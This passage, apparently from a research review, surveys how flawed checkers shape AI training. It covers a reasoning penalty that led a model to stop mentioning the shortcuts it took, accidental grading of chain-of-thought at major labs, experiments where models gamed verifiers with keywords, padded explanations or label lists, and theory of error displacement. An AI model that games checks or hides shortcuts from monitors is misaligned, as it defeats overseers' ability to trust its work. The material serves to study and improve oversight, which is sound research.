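The rise in unmentioned shortcuts fits the definition of displacement. The penalty covered only mentioned shortcuts, unmentioned ones became more common, and the comparison run links this increase to the penalty.

Yet this differs from the displacement in image captions. When CLOSE rejected "toaster" and the model wrote "blender", the caption contained a new false statement. In Google's run, the same shortcut could move from the covered group to the uncovered one just because the model stopped writing about it. Someone who cares only about the number of shortcuts could reasonably say that they were only reclassified, and that the only thing that really got worse was the possible rise in their total.

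The displacement ratio is not very useful here. It is about 4 in the table, mostly because of the assumed 26% increase in the total. If the total had stayed at 200, about 50 shortcuts would have lost their mention and the ratio would have been 1, as it would for any fixed total, because each shortcut that leaves one group joins the other.

The more important harm is to the checker. If a monitor catches every shortcut the model mentions and no others, its blind-spot rate is the share of shortcuts that go unmentioned. That rate rose from 11.2% to 36.4% without any change to the monitor. A chain of thought that mentions no shortcut also became weaker evidence of an honest solution. In the table, about one in 37 solutions without a mention is a shortcut at the start, and about one in nine at the end.

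*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) offers a way to measure this loss. It treats monitorability as the quantity

I(Y; Z | X)

Here X is the prompt, Z is the reasoning and Y is the property that the monitor checks for, such as whether the output takes a shortcut. The formula gives the *mutual information* between Y and Z given X, which is how much our uncertainty about the property falls when we read the reasoning, if we already know the prompt. It is zero if the reasoning looks the same whether or not the model takes a shortcut.

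If we treat all the prompts in the example as alike, the uncertainty about whether a solution is a shortcut is 0.72 bits at the start. Knowing whether the reasoning mentions a shortcut removes 0.57 bits of that, or 79%. At the end, knowing this removes 0.40 of 0.81 bits, or 49%. The penalty made the reasoning much less informative, even though the reasoning still mentioned most shortcuts.

A fixed list of objects does not lose information in this way, because it matches the word "toaster" equally well before and after CLOSE uses it. Reasoning text is useful only while what the model writes depends on what it does. Training that weakens this dependence also affects anyone who later uses the text for another purpose, such as monitoring the finished model.

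The loss may be avoidable. The same paper proposes rewarding the model for reasoning that carries information about its whole output, O. Developers would not need labels for each kind of misconduct, because this broader quantity includes the information about any property of the output:

I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | X, Y)

However, the model could increase the total through the last term alone by writing more about harmless details of its output. The paper acknowledges that the method may not make a given property easier to monitor. It assumes that training only adds information about the output to the reasoning and never removes any. A penalty like the one in Google's run breaks this assumption because it rewards the model for removing information that a monitor needs.

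### What developers do with reasoning text now

Dragan and Popa present the training run as an example of why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. OpenAI has a policy against grading reasoning directly during reinforcement learning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) had already warned that readable reasoning is a fragile safeguard. Researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic helped write it, so the leading developers largely agree on this point.

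The policy has been hard to follow. Using a new automated system, OpenAI found that during some training runs it had graded the reasoning of released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and several Instant and mini models. GPT-5.5 was not affected. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, language models that helped set the reward could see the reasoning of the models being trained.

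Anthropic made a similar mistake. The reward process had access to the reasoning in about 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and the problem also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* treats this as a failure of process, but notes that Anthropic's case for the model's safety did not rely much on readable reasoning. It also praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of the reward, but that praise turned out to be too generous.

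OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability in the affected models, although it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research mostly agreed. OpenAI's finding is compatible with Google's result, because a grader that can see the reasoning puts pressure on it only if the text changes the score. OpenAI's graders may rarely have lowered a score because of what they read there, whereas Google's run specifically penalized shortcuts. OpenAI still expects monitorability to decline under enough pressure, and it has kept its policy.

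Models may also differ in how easily they can keep a topic out of their reasoning. Cheng reports that Gemini models generally control their chains of thought better than OpenAI's models do on a benchmark called CoTControl. A model with more control might respond to a penalty sooner, but nobody has tested whether this explains the different results.

Long reasoning is expensive, so developers often train models to keep it short, a pressure unrelated to misconduct. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) compares three ways of doing this on three reasoning models. It examines whether the reasoning helps an observer predict the model's answers to related questions and whether a monitor can use it. As its title indicates, shorter reasoning is not always less informative.

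Earlier results on length penalties were mixed. One study that the paper cites found that penalizing word count had no consistent effect on monitorability, although the models learned to get around the penalty by reasoning in Chinese. Another found, as predicted, that length penalties made reasoning harder to monitor in toy tasks. There is less reason to expect harm from a length penalty than from a penalty for mentioning a shortcut, because a model under a length penalty can still mention the shortcut briefly.

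Training may distort a model's reasoning even when the reward does not depend on that reasoning. In toy environments, *[Research Note] Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* found that penalizing a model for mentioning something in its final output also made the model mention it less in its reasoning. Baum argues that rewards for completing a task can favour *motivated reasoning*, in which a model reasons its way to the conclusion that earns reward, even if the reasoning is not graded. Baum argues from incentives and does not measure how often this happens.

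A developer who discovers a shortcut by reading the model's reasoning can still fix the task that allowed it or add a check on the solution itself. Penalizing only the responses where the developer noticed the shortcut would recreate the problem, because the penalty would again depend on what the model wrote. Checks on solutions also have gaps, as the tests for bug fixes do, but they don't directly reward the model for leaving a shortcut out of its reasoning.

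## Training runs with a deliberately flawed checker

Google could compare its accidental penalty with only one other run, and most field cases have no comparison. Researchers get firmer evidence when they train the same model with a sound checker and with a flawed one, on a task where they know the right answers. Four studies from 2026 did this, and the effect of the flaw ranged from total collapse to a difference of 0.20 points.

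### Random and systematic errors

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes random from systematic checker errors. The probability of a *random* error depends only on whether the response is correct. A *systematic* error depends on something in the question or the response, such as a particular word. A model can learn to exploit only systematic errors, for example by writing that word.

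Random errors therefore weaken the training signal without pointing it at anything else. Suppose a checker accepts a fraction ε of wrong responses, its blind-spot rate, and rejects a fraction δ of correct ones. A correct response then earns 1 − δ on average and a wrong one earns ε. The difference is

J = 1 − ε − δ

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) describes random checker error with an index, J, which is 1 minus the sum of two error rates: how often the checker accepts wrong answers and how often it rejects right ones. If those rates are 0.3 and 0.2, correct responses still earn 0.5 more than wrong ones on average, so training should still favour them, but less strongly. Gupta and Joshi report that experiments on code generation agreed with the prediction that models learn when J is positive and collapse when it is negative. At the same J, accepting wrong answers did more harm than rejecting right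 ones.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested random checker errors on MBPP, a set of short Python problems. Qwen3-8B wrote a group of programs for each problem, and the researchers reversed the verdicts on a random fraction p of the groups. Reversing a group's verdicts turns every push towards a program into an equal push away from it, so the average push is 1 − 2p times its normal size, or 60% when p is 0.2. With 20% of groups reversed, the average score was within one point of the 0.890 that the model reached with correct verdicts. At 30% it was two points lower, and from 40% it dropped sharply. The differences at 20% and 30% are smaller than the uncertainty, since the 95% interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

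Plesner and colleagues drew new random errors each time a problem came up, so no wrong program earned a reward consistently. They note that this does not model a persistent blind spot. Random errors can still do serious harm. Gupta and Joshi cite a run in which Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of rewards were reversed, although J was still 0.4.

### A word that always earns the reward

Egashira and colleagues used sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, whose answers a program can compute. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps and changed only the checker. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on 500 new sums. The first row uses the same sampling temperature as training.

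| Checker | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| Sound | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formatting mark | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
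| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Systematic rejections did little lasting harm because the models learned to avoid them. Even a checker that rejected every English answer only delayed learning. Qwen switched to Chinese, while OLMo added repetitive words that misled the language detector.

Systematic acceptances were much worse, and the two keywords had very different effects. When the keyword was "Certainly", the model put it at the start and then mostly solved the sum as usual, but once the word guaranteed the reward, training no longer pushed the model to get more sums right. When the keyword was "python", the model wrote Python-like code and made up its output. For the sum above, it gave −33.054 instead of the correct 79.637.

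The "python" run meets a strict standard for displacement. Qwen's wrong answers rose by 20 percentage points, from 79.4% to 99.4%, and the run with the sound checker shows that the training itself did not cause the increase. Wrong answers without the word can have fallen by at most 79.4 points, so the displacement ratio is at least 1.25.

To explain the difference between the keywords, Egashira and colleagues measured a phrase's *conditional advantage*. They calculated each response's advantage from its true correctness, then averaged this over the responses that contained the phrase. The result is positive if such responses are correct more often than others to the same question. They then trained OLMo about 60 times, each time with a different three-word phrase that always earned the reward. Four of these runs show the pattern:

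| Rewarded phrase | Frequency before training | Conditional advantage | Final true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

The first two phrases are part of normal working, so the model could use them and still get the sum right. "Reason step by" comes from the instructions, and the model ended up repeating the instructions without answering. "Let me verify" also appeared with wrong answers, but it was rarer, and the reward for correct answers eliminated it before the model could learn to rely on it.

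The checker's initial error rate did not predict how much it harmed the models. The models, especially OLMo, did worse when the checker accepted near misses on only one side of the correct answer than when it accepted them on both sides, even though the one-sided checker accepted fewer wrong answers at the start. This was probably because the one-sided reward favoured errors in that direction. When the checker accepted near misses on both sides, the blind-spot rate rose to nearly 1 by about step 50, so almost every response earned the reward and the model had little left to learn from.

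When "python" earned the reward only half the time, the model did not exploit it, and training went almost as well as with the sound checker. Using the sound checker on every tenth step mostly fixed the runs that had stalled, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it on every second step. In most cases the model kept using the rewarded pattern and learned to combine it with correct work.

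These flaws are simpler than those of real checkers, and the task is narrow. The results on this task are consistent across three repetitions and three training algorithms, and they also hold for a larger model with 32 billion parameters.

### Explanations that cite too much

In Arunkumar and colleagues' experiment on access-control rules, training against a flawed checker lowered the true score from 0.731. The checker tested whether the facts in an explanation were *sufficient*, meaning that they settled the decision whatever the other facts were. Adding irrelevant facts never makes a sufficient set insufficient, so the model learned to pad its explanations with them.

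The true score combines precision, the fraction of cited facts that mattered, with recall, the fraction of necessary facts that the explanation cited. Late in training, the model cited eight facts to explain why a policy had blocked an intern's email, but only three of them mattered. Precision was 3/8 and recall was 1, so the true score was 0.55, while the flawed checker gave the explanation 1.00.

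Arunkumar and colleagues trained the same model for 150 steps with each of several other flawed checkers. The last column gives the *selection error*, which is the probability that a checker prefers the worse of two explanations. They measured it on prepared examples, without using the model they were training. Where a cell has two scores, they come from two runs.

| Checker | True score after training | Selection error |
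|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.838, 0.905 | 0 |
| Sufficiency | 0.667, 0.639 | 0.209 |
| Recall without precision | 0.692 | 0.193 |
| Decision only, ignoring the reasons | 0.714 | 0.453 |
| Misreads each fact 5% of the time | 0.821 | 0.080 |
| Misreads each fact 15% of the time | 0.678, 0.648 | 0.192 |
| Missing one rule | 0.875, 0.840 | 0.066 |
| A language model reads the explanation | 0.865 | 0.090 |

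The sufficiency and recall checkers led to displacement. The number of facts cited rose from between five and six to about eight with these checkers, but fell to about four with the exact checker. The checker that checked only the decision did a different kind of harm, because nearly every response already stated the right decision. These responses all earned the same reward, so the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps.

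The random misreading rates in this experiment and the MBPP experiment measure different things, so their effects are not directly comparable, although the misreadings look more harmful here. Each of the ten facts an explanation can cite here has a 15% chance of being misread, so at least one misreading affects about 80% of explanations (1 − 0.85¹⁰).

A checker can have a serious flaw without harming training. In an audit before training, removing one rule from the checker's copy of a policy changed 10.1% of all decisions, which nobody could notice without the correct policy. Yet models trained with a rule missing from each policy did as well as those trained with the exact checker. Training compares responses to the same prompt, and the flawed checker usually still scored the better explanation higher, even when its scores were far too low. This result applies only to training explanations.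 A system that used the incomplete policy to control access would get the changed decisions wrong.

The language model, Claude Haiku, also did no measurable harm. Its run ended at 0.865, compared with an average of 0.871 for the exact checker. But Haiku only identified which facts an explanation cited, and an exact program determined which ones mattered. The result comes from a single run and is little evidence about judges that make the whole decision.

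The harm from the sufficiency checker recurred on other hardware and with a second model, but it was smaller. In the original runs, training with the checker did 0.218 worse than exact training. In ten further runs the gap was between 0.017 and 0.096, and in seven of them it was clearly larger than chance. Arunkumar and colleagues tested several explanations for the smaller gap, including the numerical precision of the model, and none accounted for it.

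### Lists instead of rules

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of trains, some heading east and some west, and asked for a rule that explained the difference. A correct rule might be that a train goes east if it has a red car. The usual checker applies the rule to those trains and compares the results with their labeled directions.

A model can pass this check without finding any rule by listing each train's label, as in "train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is eastbound" and so on. Some answers presented the list as a rule, such as saying that a train goes east if it has car 0_1 or any of several other named cars. Helff and colleagues suggest that optimization may favour concealing the shortcut. A simpler explanation is that the model put its list in the form of a rule because the task required one.

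To expose the lists, the researchers renamed the trains and cars and changed nothing else. Train 0 might become t1 and its red car c1. The new problem is logically equivalent to the old one, so a rule about red cars still gives the right labels, but a list that mentions train 0 fails because no train has that name any more. The test needs only the model's original answer, so it also works on commercial models whose reasoning is hidden.

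Helff and colleagues then trained two copies of Olmo-3-7B for about 500 steps, one with the usual checker and the other with a checker that used the renamed problems. They scored both models' answers with both checkers, out of 10 points. For the model trained with the usual checker, the two scores rose together until about step 250. After that, the score on the original problems kept rising while the score on the renamed ones levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart. If each list earned the full 10 points, that gap means about 35% of the answers were lists. For the model trained with the renaming checker, the gap stayed near zero.

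Lists became more common with the usual checker but not with the other, so this is displacement. The true score stalled but did not fall, as in the "Certainly" run. Helff and colleagues trained only one copy with each checker, but the gap is large and kept growing for half the run.

Helff and colleagues also found such lists in finished models, on a benchmark of 1,000 problems. GPT-5 Nano gave lists for 184 of the 250 hardest problems (74%) and found a correct rule for only 3%. GPT-5 Mini gave none at its lowest reasoning setting, 32 at the medium one and over 80 at the highest. Models trained without this kind of reinforcement learning gave none. The paired training runs are better evidence about the cause, because the finished models differ in many other ways and Helff and colleagues had to presume how OpenAI had trained its models.

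### Leaky tests with almost no effect

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied an unintended flaw. MBPP comes with about three tests per problem, and these let some wrong programs pass. A later project wrote about 105 extra tests for each problem. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 problems, using the original tests as the reward in five runs and the extra tests in another five. Each run lasted 400 steps. Zhang preregistered the main comparison, including the rule that a difference under 1.5 points would count as harmless.

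On 292 other problems, the models trained on the stronger tests scored 0.20 points higher, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to 0.74. During training, scores had been 8.37 points higher on the original tests than on the stronger ones. Almost all of that gap therefore came from the original tests being easier. Rajan cites this experiment.

The original tests rewarded some wrong code. About 15% of the programs they accepted failed the extra tests, and an audit found that nearly half of those were wrong. In most of the others, the extra tests were at fault. So about 7% of the rewarded programs were wrong. This share did not grow during training, and the untrained models already made the same mistakes, so training had left existing errors in place.

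Zhang also trained two other small models for 800 steps and again found no growth. The evidence is good for one of them but weaker for the other, where the experiment had about a 63% chance of missing a rise of four percentage points.

The result has limits. The models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, the problems were short, and five runs could not reliably detect a true difference of 0.2 to 1.5 points. Training also raised scores on the new MBPP problems by less than three points with either set of tests, so the flaw had little improvement to reduce. On new problems where the original tests were known to be weak, the first model scored 1.6 points lower after training on the original tests and a second model scored 1.4 points higher, but neither difference is firmly established.

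### Why the results differ

A flaw can affect training only if the model's output triggers it. An instruction-tuned version of Qwen never wrote "python" while doing sums, so the flaw that ruined the two base models had no effect on it. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which researchers planted eight biases in a judge. Models exploited six after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two. Developers can't tell from an average error rate which flaws a model will find. This is one reason to search the checker for exploitable bugs before training, as *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes.

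But early exposure to the flaw is not enough to make a model exploit it more often. Zhang's models earned rewards for wrong programs from the first steps, and those programs still did not become more common. This is probably because they were failed attempts at the right answer and were no easier to write than correct programs. When a group contained both kinds, both earned the same reward, so the reward did not favour the wrong one. In about 12% of the groups with an accepted program, every accepted program failed the extra tests, so only wrong programs were rewarded. Even so, each test suite had its own gaps, and a wrong program that passed one suite would not help with the next problem. For the problem that contributed the most wrong programs over the whole of training, all 55 were different.

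The flaws that did damage could each be exploited with a single trick that worked on every problem. A model can write "Certainly", cite every fact or list every train without solving anything, and training on one problem strengthens the habit on all the others. Such a trick helps more when the real task is harder. This fits GPT-5 Nano's results, which included 37 lists on the second-easiest quarter of the problems and 184 on the hardest.

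Exploiting some flaws also takes a capable model. When Arunkumar and colleagues trained a weaker model against the sufficiency checker, the harm was too small to distinguish from chance. When they first gave the same model more training on example explanations, the harm rose from 0.017 to 0.087. A model that is too weak to exploit a flaw may therefore start to do so as it improves.

Training length matters when the model needs time to find the trick. At step 200 of the train experiment, the two checkers still agreed. Olmo-3-32B gave no lists on the benchmark, while Olmo-3.1-32B, which had longer reinforcement learning, gave 13. However, the 800-step runs on leaky tests suggest that more training does not create pressure where none exists. Moya and colleagues derive a condition under which accepted errors make up a growing share of accepted responses, and this condition can start or stop holding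 as the model changes.

This explanation came after the results, and no experiment has varied all three factors together. The four studies also used different models, tasks and training methods. An obvious test would be to repeat Zhang's comparison with coding agents, which work on longer tasks and can find tricks that work across many test suites, such as detecting when a test is running. Gupta and Joshi searched for studies up to September 2026 and found audits of the checkers used with agents, but no studies of training against those checkers. The Qwen Team's runs with and without a monitor are similar to the proposed test, but they varied the penalty for copying and did not change the quality of the tests.

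## When errors disappear, stay, or move

The runs with planted flaws suggest that a model exploits a checker when one trick works on many problems. That cannot explain the captions written under a word ban, which involve no training, or the X-ray reports that simply became shorter. The table compares the main cases. A baseline is a measurement of the same system without the pressure or with a better checker.

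| Case | Pressure | What the checker covered | What fell | What rose | Baseline | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions, official list | Blocking words | 337 types of object | Listed hallucinations, 159 to 0 | Unlisted hallucinations, 153 to 210 | Same model and images | Displacement, with omission |
| Captions, longer list | Blocking words | Over 21,000 nouns | All hallucinations, 312 to 9 | Missing objects | Same model and images | Removal, with omission |
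| Captions, fidelity reward | Training | Contradictions of human captions | Hallucinations, on short and long lists | Vague wording | Untrained model | Removal, with omission |
| X-ray reports, RadGraph reward | Training | Findings and how they relate | Report length, by over half | Missing findings, probably | Untrained model | Omission |
| X-ray reports, GLEU reward | Training | Shared word sequences | Errors, by seven scores | Nothing measured | Untrained model | Removal |
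| Long answers, truth reward | Training | Claims without support | Unsupported claims, 56.5% to 27.6% | Missing facts | Untrained model | Omission |
| Toxicity, RAD steering | Choice of each token | Toxicity, by a learned score | Explicit and implied toxicity | Nothing measured | Unsteered model | Removal |
| Coding agents, SpecBench | Revision and selection | Features one at a time | Visible test failures | Unknown | None | Unknown, probably mostly residue |
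| Data-table library | Revision | A demonstration page | Test failures | Misplaced functions, 0 of 6 runs to 7 of 12 | Agents without the tests | Displacement |
| Bug fixes | Selection of training data | Inputs in the tests | Unknown | Unknown | None | Unknown |
| Reasoning penalty | Training | Shortcuts the model mentions | Hacking terms, by 61% | Unmentioned share of shortcuts, 11.2% to 36.4% | Start of training, and a second run | Displacement |
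| Sums, "python" accepted | Training | Wrong answers without the word | Wrong answers without the word | All wrong answers, 79.4% to 99.4% | Run with a sound checker | Displacement |
| Explanations, sufficiency checker | Training | Missing facts | Insufficient explanations | Irrelevant facts | Run with an exact checker | Displacement |
| Short programs, leaky tests | Training | About three inputs per problem | Failed programs, slightly | Nothing measured | Runs with more tests | Residue |

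The table cannot show how often errors move in general, because researchers designed some of these experiments to make a model fail, and runs in which nothing went wrong are less likely to be published. It also lacks a baseline for two cases, SpecBench and the bug fixes, which are among the closest to ordinary software development.

Comparing tasks partly substitutes for a baseline. Rajan checked how often 134 public submissions to SWE-bench Verified solved each of 49 tasks. The submissions solved the hackable tasks, whose tests accept a wrong fix, 28.6 percentage points more often than other tasks of the same rated difficulty. Most of that gap arises because an attacker can only hack a task whose tests it can pass, and other models find such tasks easier too. When Rajan compared hackable tasks only with others that the attacker had passed, a modest difference remained, which randomly labelling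 the tasks would produce about 14 times in 1,000. Weak tests therefore probably raise scores a little, but the comparison does not show that optimization made wrong fixes more common.

### Growth: when training favours accepted errors

Moya and colleagues model training against a checker that never changes and accepts every correct response. Each response is then correct, rejected or an accepted error. The checker accepts a response with probability *p*, and a share *q* of accepted responses are wrong. Correct responses therefore have probability *p*(1 − *q*), and accepted errors have probability *pq*.

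Suppose training raises *p* from 0.6 to 0.8 and *q* from 0.2 to 0.5. The average reward equals *p*, so it rises by a third. The share of correct responses falls from 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 to 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40, and the share of accepted errors rises from 0.12 to 0.40.

Two effects compete here. Higher acceptance adds correct responses, and a larger wrong share takes them away. According to Proposition 3.1 of the paper, reward rises while correctness falls over some stretch of training if and only if, at some moment,

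*p* × (rate of change of *q*) > (1 − *q*) × (rate of change of *p*)

We can check this on the example using the averages of the starting and final values, 0.7 for *p* and 0.35 for *q*. The left side is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 and the right side is 0.65 × 0.2 = 0.13. The difference, 0.08, equals the drop in correct responses. Rejected responses fell by 0.2 and accepted errors rose by 0.28, which gives a displacement ratio of 1.4.

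Accepted errors can become more common under much weaker conditions. If *q* had stayed at 0.2, accepted errors would have risen from 0.12 to 0.16, and correct responses from 0.48 to 0.64. To keep accepted errors at 0.12, training would have had to lower *q* to 0.15. We should therefore expect some displacement when training turns rejected responses into accepted ones without changing *q*.

Whether *q* itself grows depends on two forces. Training makes accepted responses more probable, so each update also pushes towards accepted errors, in proportion to their share. Moya and colleagues call this *hack bias*, and it never makes the errors less probable.

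The other force, *leakage*, is a side effect of learning to prefer correct responses to rejected ones. The same change in the model may also favour errors the checker accepts over correct responses. For example, if a checker reads only the end of an answer, a model that learns to get the ending right may produce more answers with a good ending and a wrong beginning. Leakage is negative when learning what makes a response correct reduces the share of accepted errors.

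Proposition 3.2 states that *q* grows if and only if

(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + *q* ‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

G stands for correct responses, H for accepted errors and N for rejected responses. Each s is the direction in which changing the model's parameters raises that group's log probability fastest. The first term is leakage and the second is hack bias.

The paper's simplest example has one response of each kind, and the model has a separate adjustable score for each. Leakage is then −1 and hack bias is 2*q*. The wrong share therefore grows only if it is already above one half, because training raises the score of the more common accepted response by a larger amount.

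A language model uses the same parameters for different responses, so the threshold can be higher or lower and can shift during training. Moya and colleagues ran small simulations from three starting values of *q*. When *q* began at 0.1, reward and correctness both improved. At 0.3, correctness improved and then declined, and at 0.5 it declined throughout.

The researchers also trained Qwen2-0.5B to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules. The checker checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning. They first trained the model on examples of which 30% were correct, 30% were wrong but would pass the checker, and 40% were wrong and would fail it. After 20 rounds of reinforcement learning, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to new prompts, but only 2.2% of all its answers were correct.

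In this experiment, the prompt supplied the trick and the examples demonstrated it, so it was easy to find. The result confirms that the mechanism works in a language model, but gives little evidence of how often a model would find such a trick by itself.

A threshold in the starting value of *q* might explain why two of the keyword runs ended differently. "Reason step by" and "let me verify" both appeared more often with wrong answers than with right ones, but rewarding the first ruined OLMo's arithmetic, while rewarding the second did little harm. Before training, OLMo got 16.2% of sums right, and "reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of its responses, compared with 5.9% for "let me verify". Even if every response with the phrase was wrong, *q* started at no more than about 44% in the first run and 27% in the second. A threshold between those two starting values would produce these results,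 but other differences between the phrases might also explain them.

The proof assumes exact updates without sampling noise. A developer also cannot tell from the checker's verdicts alone whether the condition holds, because the formula depends on which accepted responses are wrong.

### Persistence: errors that never enter training

The second model explains why uncovered errors can survive when nothing favours them. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) studies a *cascade*, which saves money by having a cheap model, the student, answer every question. A checker, another language model, accepts or rejects each answer, and a more expensive model replaces the rejected ones. Developers can then train the student on the replacements, hoping that the checker will reject fewer answers in the next round.

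Let *q₀* be the fraction of all the student's answers that are wrong at the start (unlike *q* above, which is a share of accepted answers), and let *β₀* be the blind-spot rate. The checker mistakenly accepts a fraction *q₀β₀* of all answers and catches the other errors, a fraction *q₀*(1 − *β₀*).

Only the errors it catches lead to corrections. If each round of training removes a fraction *c* of those, then after *t* rounds the student's error rate is

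*q₀β₀* + (1 − *c*)ᵗ × *q₀*(1 − *β₀*)

Over repeated rounds, the errors the checker catches shrink towards zero, while the errors it accepts remain. On difficult questions from MATH, a collection of competition problems, a student model with 7 billion parameters got 39% wrong, and the checker, GPT-4o-mini, accepted 42% of those errors. The floor on the student's error rate is therefore 0.39 × 0.42, or about 16%. If each round removed half of the detectable errors, the error rate would fall from 39% to about 17% in five rounds.

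Users would see no improvement in accuracy. Before training, the expensive model already replaces every answer that the checker rejects, so the errors that reach users are the 16% that the checker wrongly accepts and any mistakes by the expensive model. After training, users still receive those 16%. The loop does lower the cost, because fewer answers need replacing.

Learning from the detected errors may also correct some of the others. Rajput and colleagues add a spillover term *γ*, the number of undetected errors that disappear for each detected error removed. The floor then becomes

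*q₀β₀* − *γ* × *q₀*(1 − *β₀*)

They only allow *γ* to be zero or positive. If we let it be negative, the formula also describes displacement, and −*γ* is the displacement ratio. For the captions checked against the official list, *γ* is about −0.36. We can therefore use *γ* to distinguish removal, residue and displacement, but not to predict which one will occur.

Training on accepted answers as well is riskier, because it trains the student on the errors that the checker missed. In the model, this adds a fraction of the undetected errors in every round.

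Rajput and colleagues could test the floor only in an artificial classification task, because none of their training loops with real language models improved the student. For this task, the formula without spillover gave a floor of 33.4%. Errors reaching the user settled at 24.9% when the student learned only from corrections, and at 29.6% when it also learned from accepted answers. With a perfect checker, they fell to zero. The 24.9% figure implies a *γ* of about 0.83, so most of the benefit spilled over. But the task's design kept undetected errors out of the training data, so some floor was almost certain.

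The measurements on real models are more informative. When GPT-4o-mini checked answers to GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, the blind-spot rate rose from 0.12 for a student with half a billion parameters to 0.55 for one with 14 billion, then levelled off. Rajput and colleagues think stronger models make subtler mistakes. A stronger student also fails mainly on harder problems, which the checker may be unable to solve either.

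Accepted errors depend on the product *q₀β₀*, and a stronger student has a lower *q₀*, so its blind-spot rate can be higher without more errors being accepted. The cascade result is therefore compatible with SpecBench, where stronger models had smaller gaps between visible and hidden test results. A stronger model can make fewer errors overall while a larger fraction of them get past the checker.

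A better checker lowers the floor, but it can also reject correct answers. On the MATH questions, GPT-4.1 accepted only about 5% of the errors, which would put the floor near 2%. But it rejected 46% of all answers, though only 39% were wrong. By these figures, about 9 of every 100 answers were correct but were sent to the expensive model unnecessarily.

In the training loop on GSM8K, the checker's estimate of the error rate stayed near 3% while the true rate ranged from 14% to 32%. Without training, the true rate was about 13%. This was a single training run, so the exact rates could differ in another. But the gap is too large to be due to chance, and a developer who relied on the checker would not have seen it.

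This rise is not good evidence that errors moved into the blind spot, because the student's overall error rate rose too. Training damaged the student in general, apparently because it learned from a small set of difficult, unfamiliar examples. In other runs the student eventually got everything wrong.

### Reallocation: rewarding only part of the job

Economists studied partial rewards long before anyone trained language models on them. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) consider an employer who can measure only some of a worker's tasks. Their example is a proposal to pay teachers based on their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing to teach the basic skills on the test.

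In the main version of their model, a worker divides attention between tasks and, apart from pay, cares only about the total. The worker enjoys working up to a point, so a fixed wage still produces some effort, which the worker is willing to divide as the employer asks. Suppose only one of two tasks can earn a bonus, because nobody can measure the other. The worker then earns more by moving time to the measured task without working longer, so any bonus, however small, leads the worker to stop giving the unmeasured task any attention.

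If the work is worthless unless an unmeasured task is also done, the best contract is a fixed wage with no bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove this for a building contractor whose customer can measure punctuality but not care or courtesy. The result holds even if the contractor doesn't mind financial risk.

The result changes if the tasks help each other. In a more general version, the best bonus for the measured task is proportional to

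B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂ / C₂₂

B₁ and B₂ are the benefits of a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task. C₂₂ is how quickly extra effort on the unmeasured task gets harder. C₁₂ is positive if work on one task makes the other harder, and negative if it makes the other easier. With B₁, B₂ and C₂₂ all equal to 1, the expression is 0.5 when C₁₂ is 0.5 and 1.5 when C₁₂ is −0.5. Other things being equal, the bonus should be three times as large in the second case, where work on one task makes the other easier.

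Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, apply similar reasoning to an AI system whose objective includes only J of the L attributes of the world that people care about, with J smaller than L. More of any attribute is better, and each has a minimum value. The attributes are subject to a shared limit, so once the system reaches it, it can increase one attribute only by reducing another.

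Their first theorem is that if optimization settles at a final state, every unmentioned attribute is at its minimum there. Otherwise, the system could lower an unmentioned attribute slightly, use the freed resources to raise a mentioned one, and score better, so the state would not be final.

They illustrate the model with a recommendation system that affects advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100, and overall value is the sum of the four values. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 and diversity and well-being at 7 (illustrative values), no value can go below zero, and the objective includes only revenue and engagement.

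| | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Objective | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.0 | 7.0 | 2.0 | 16.0 |
| Midway | 5.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| End | 7.1 | 0.0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

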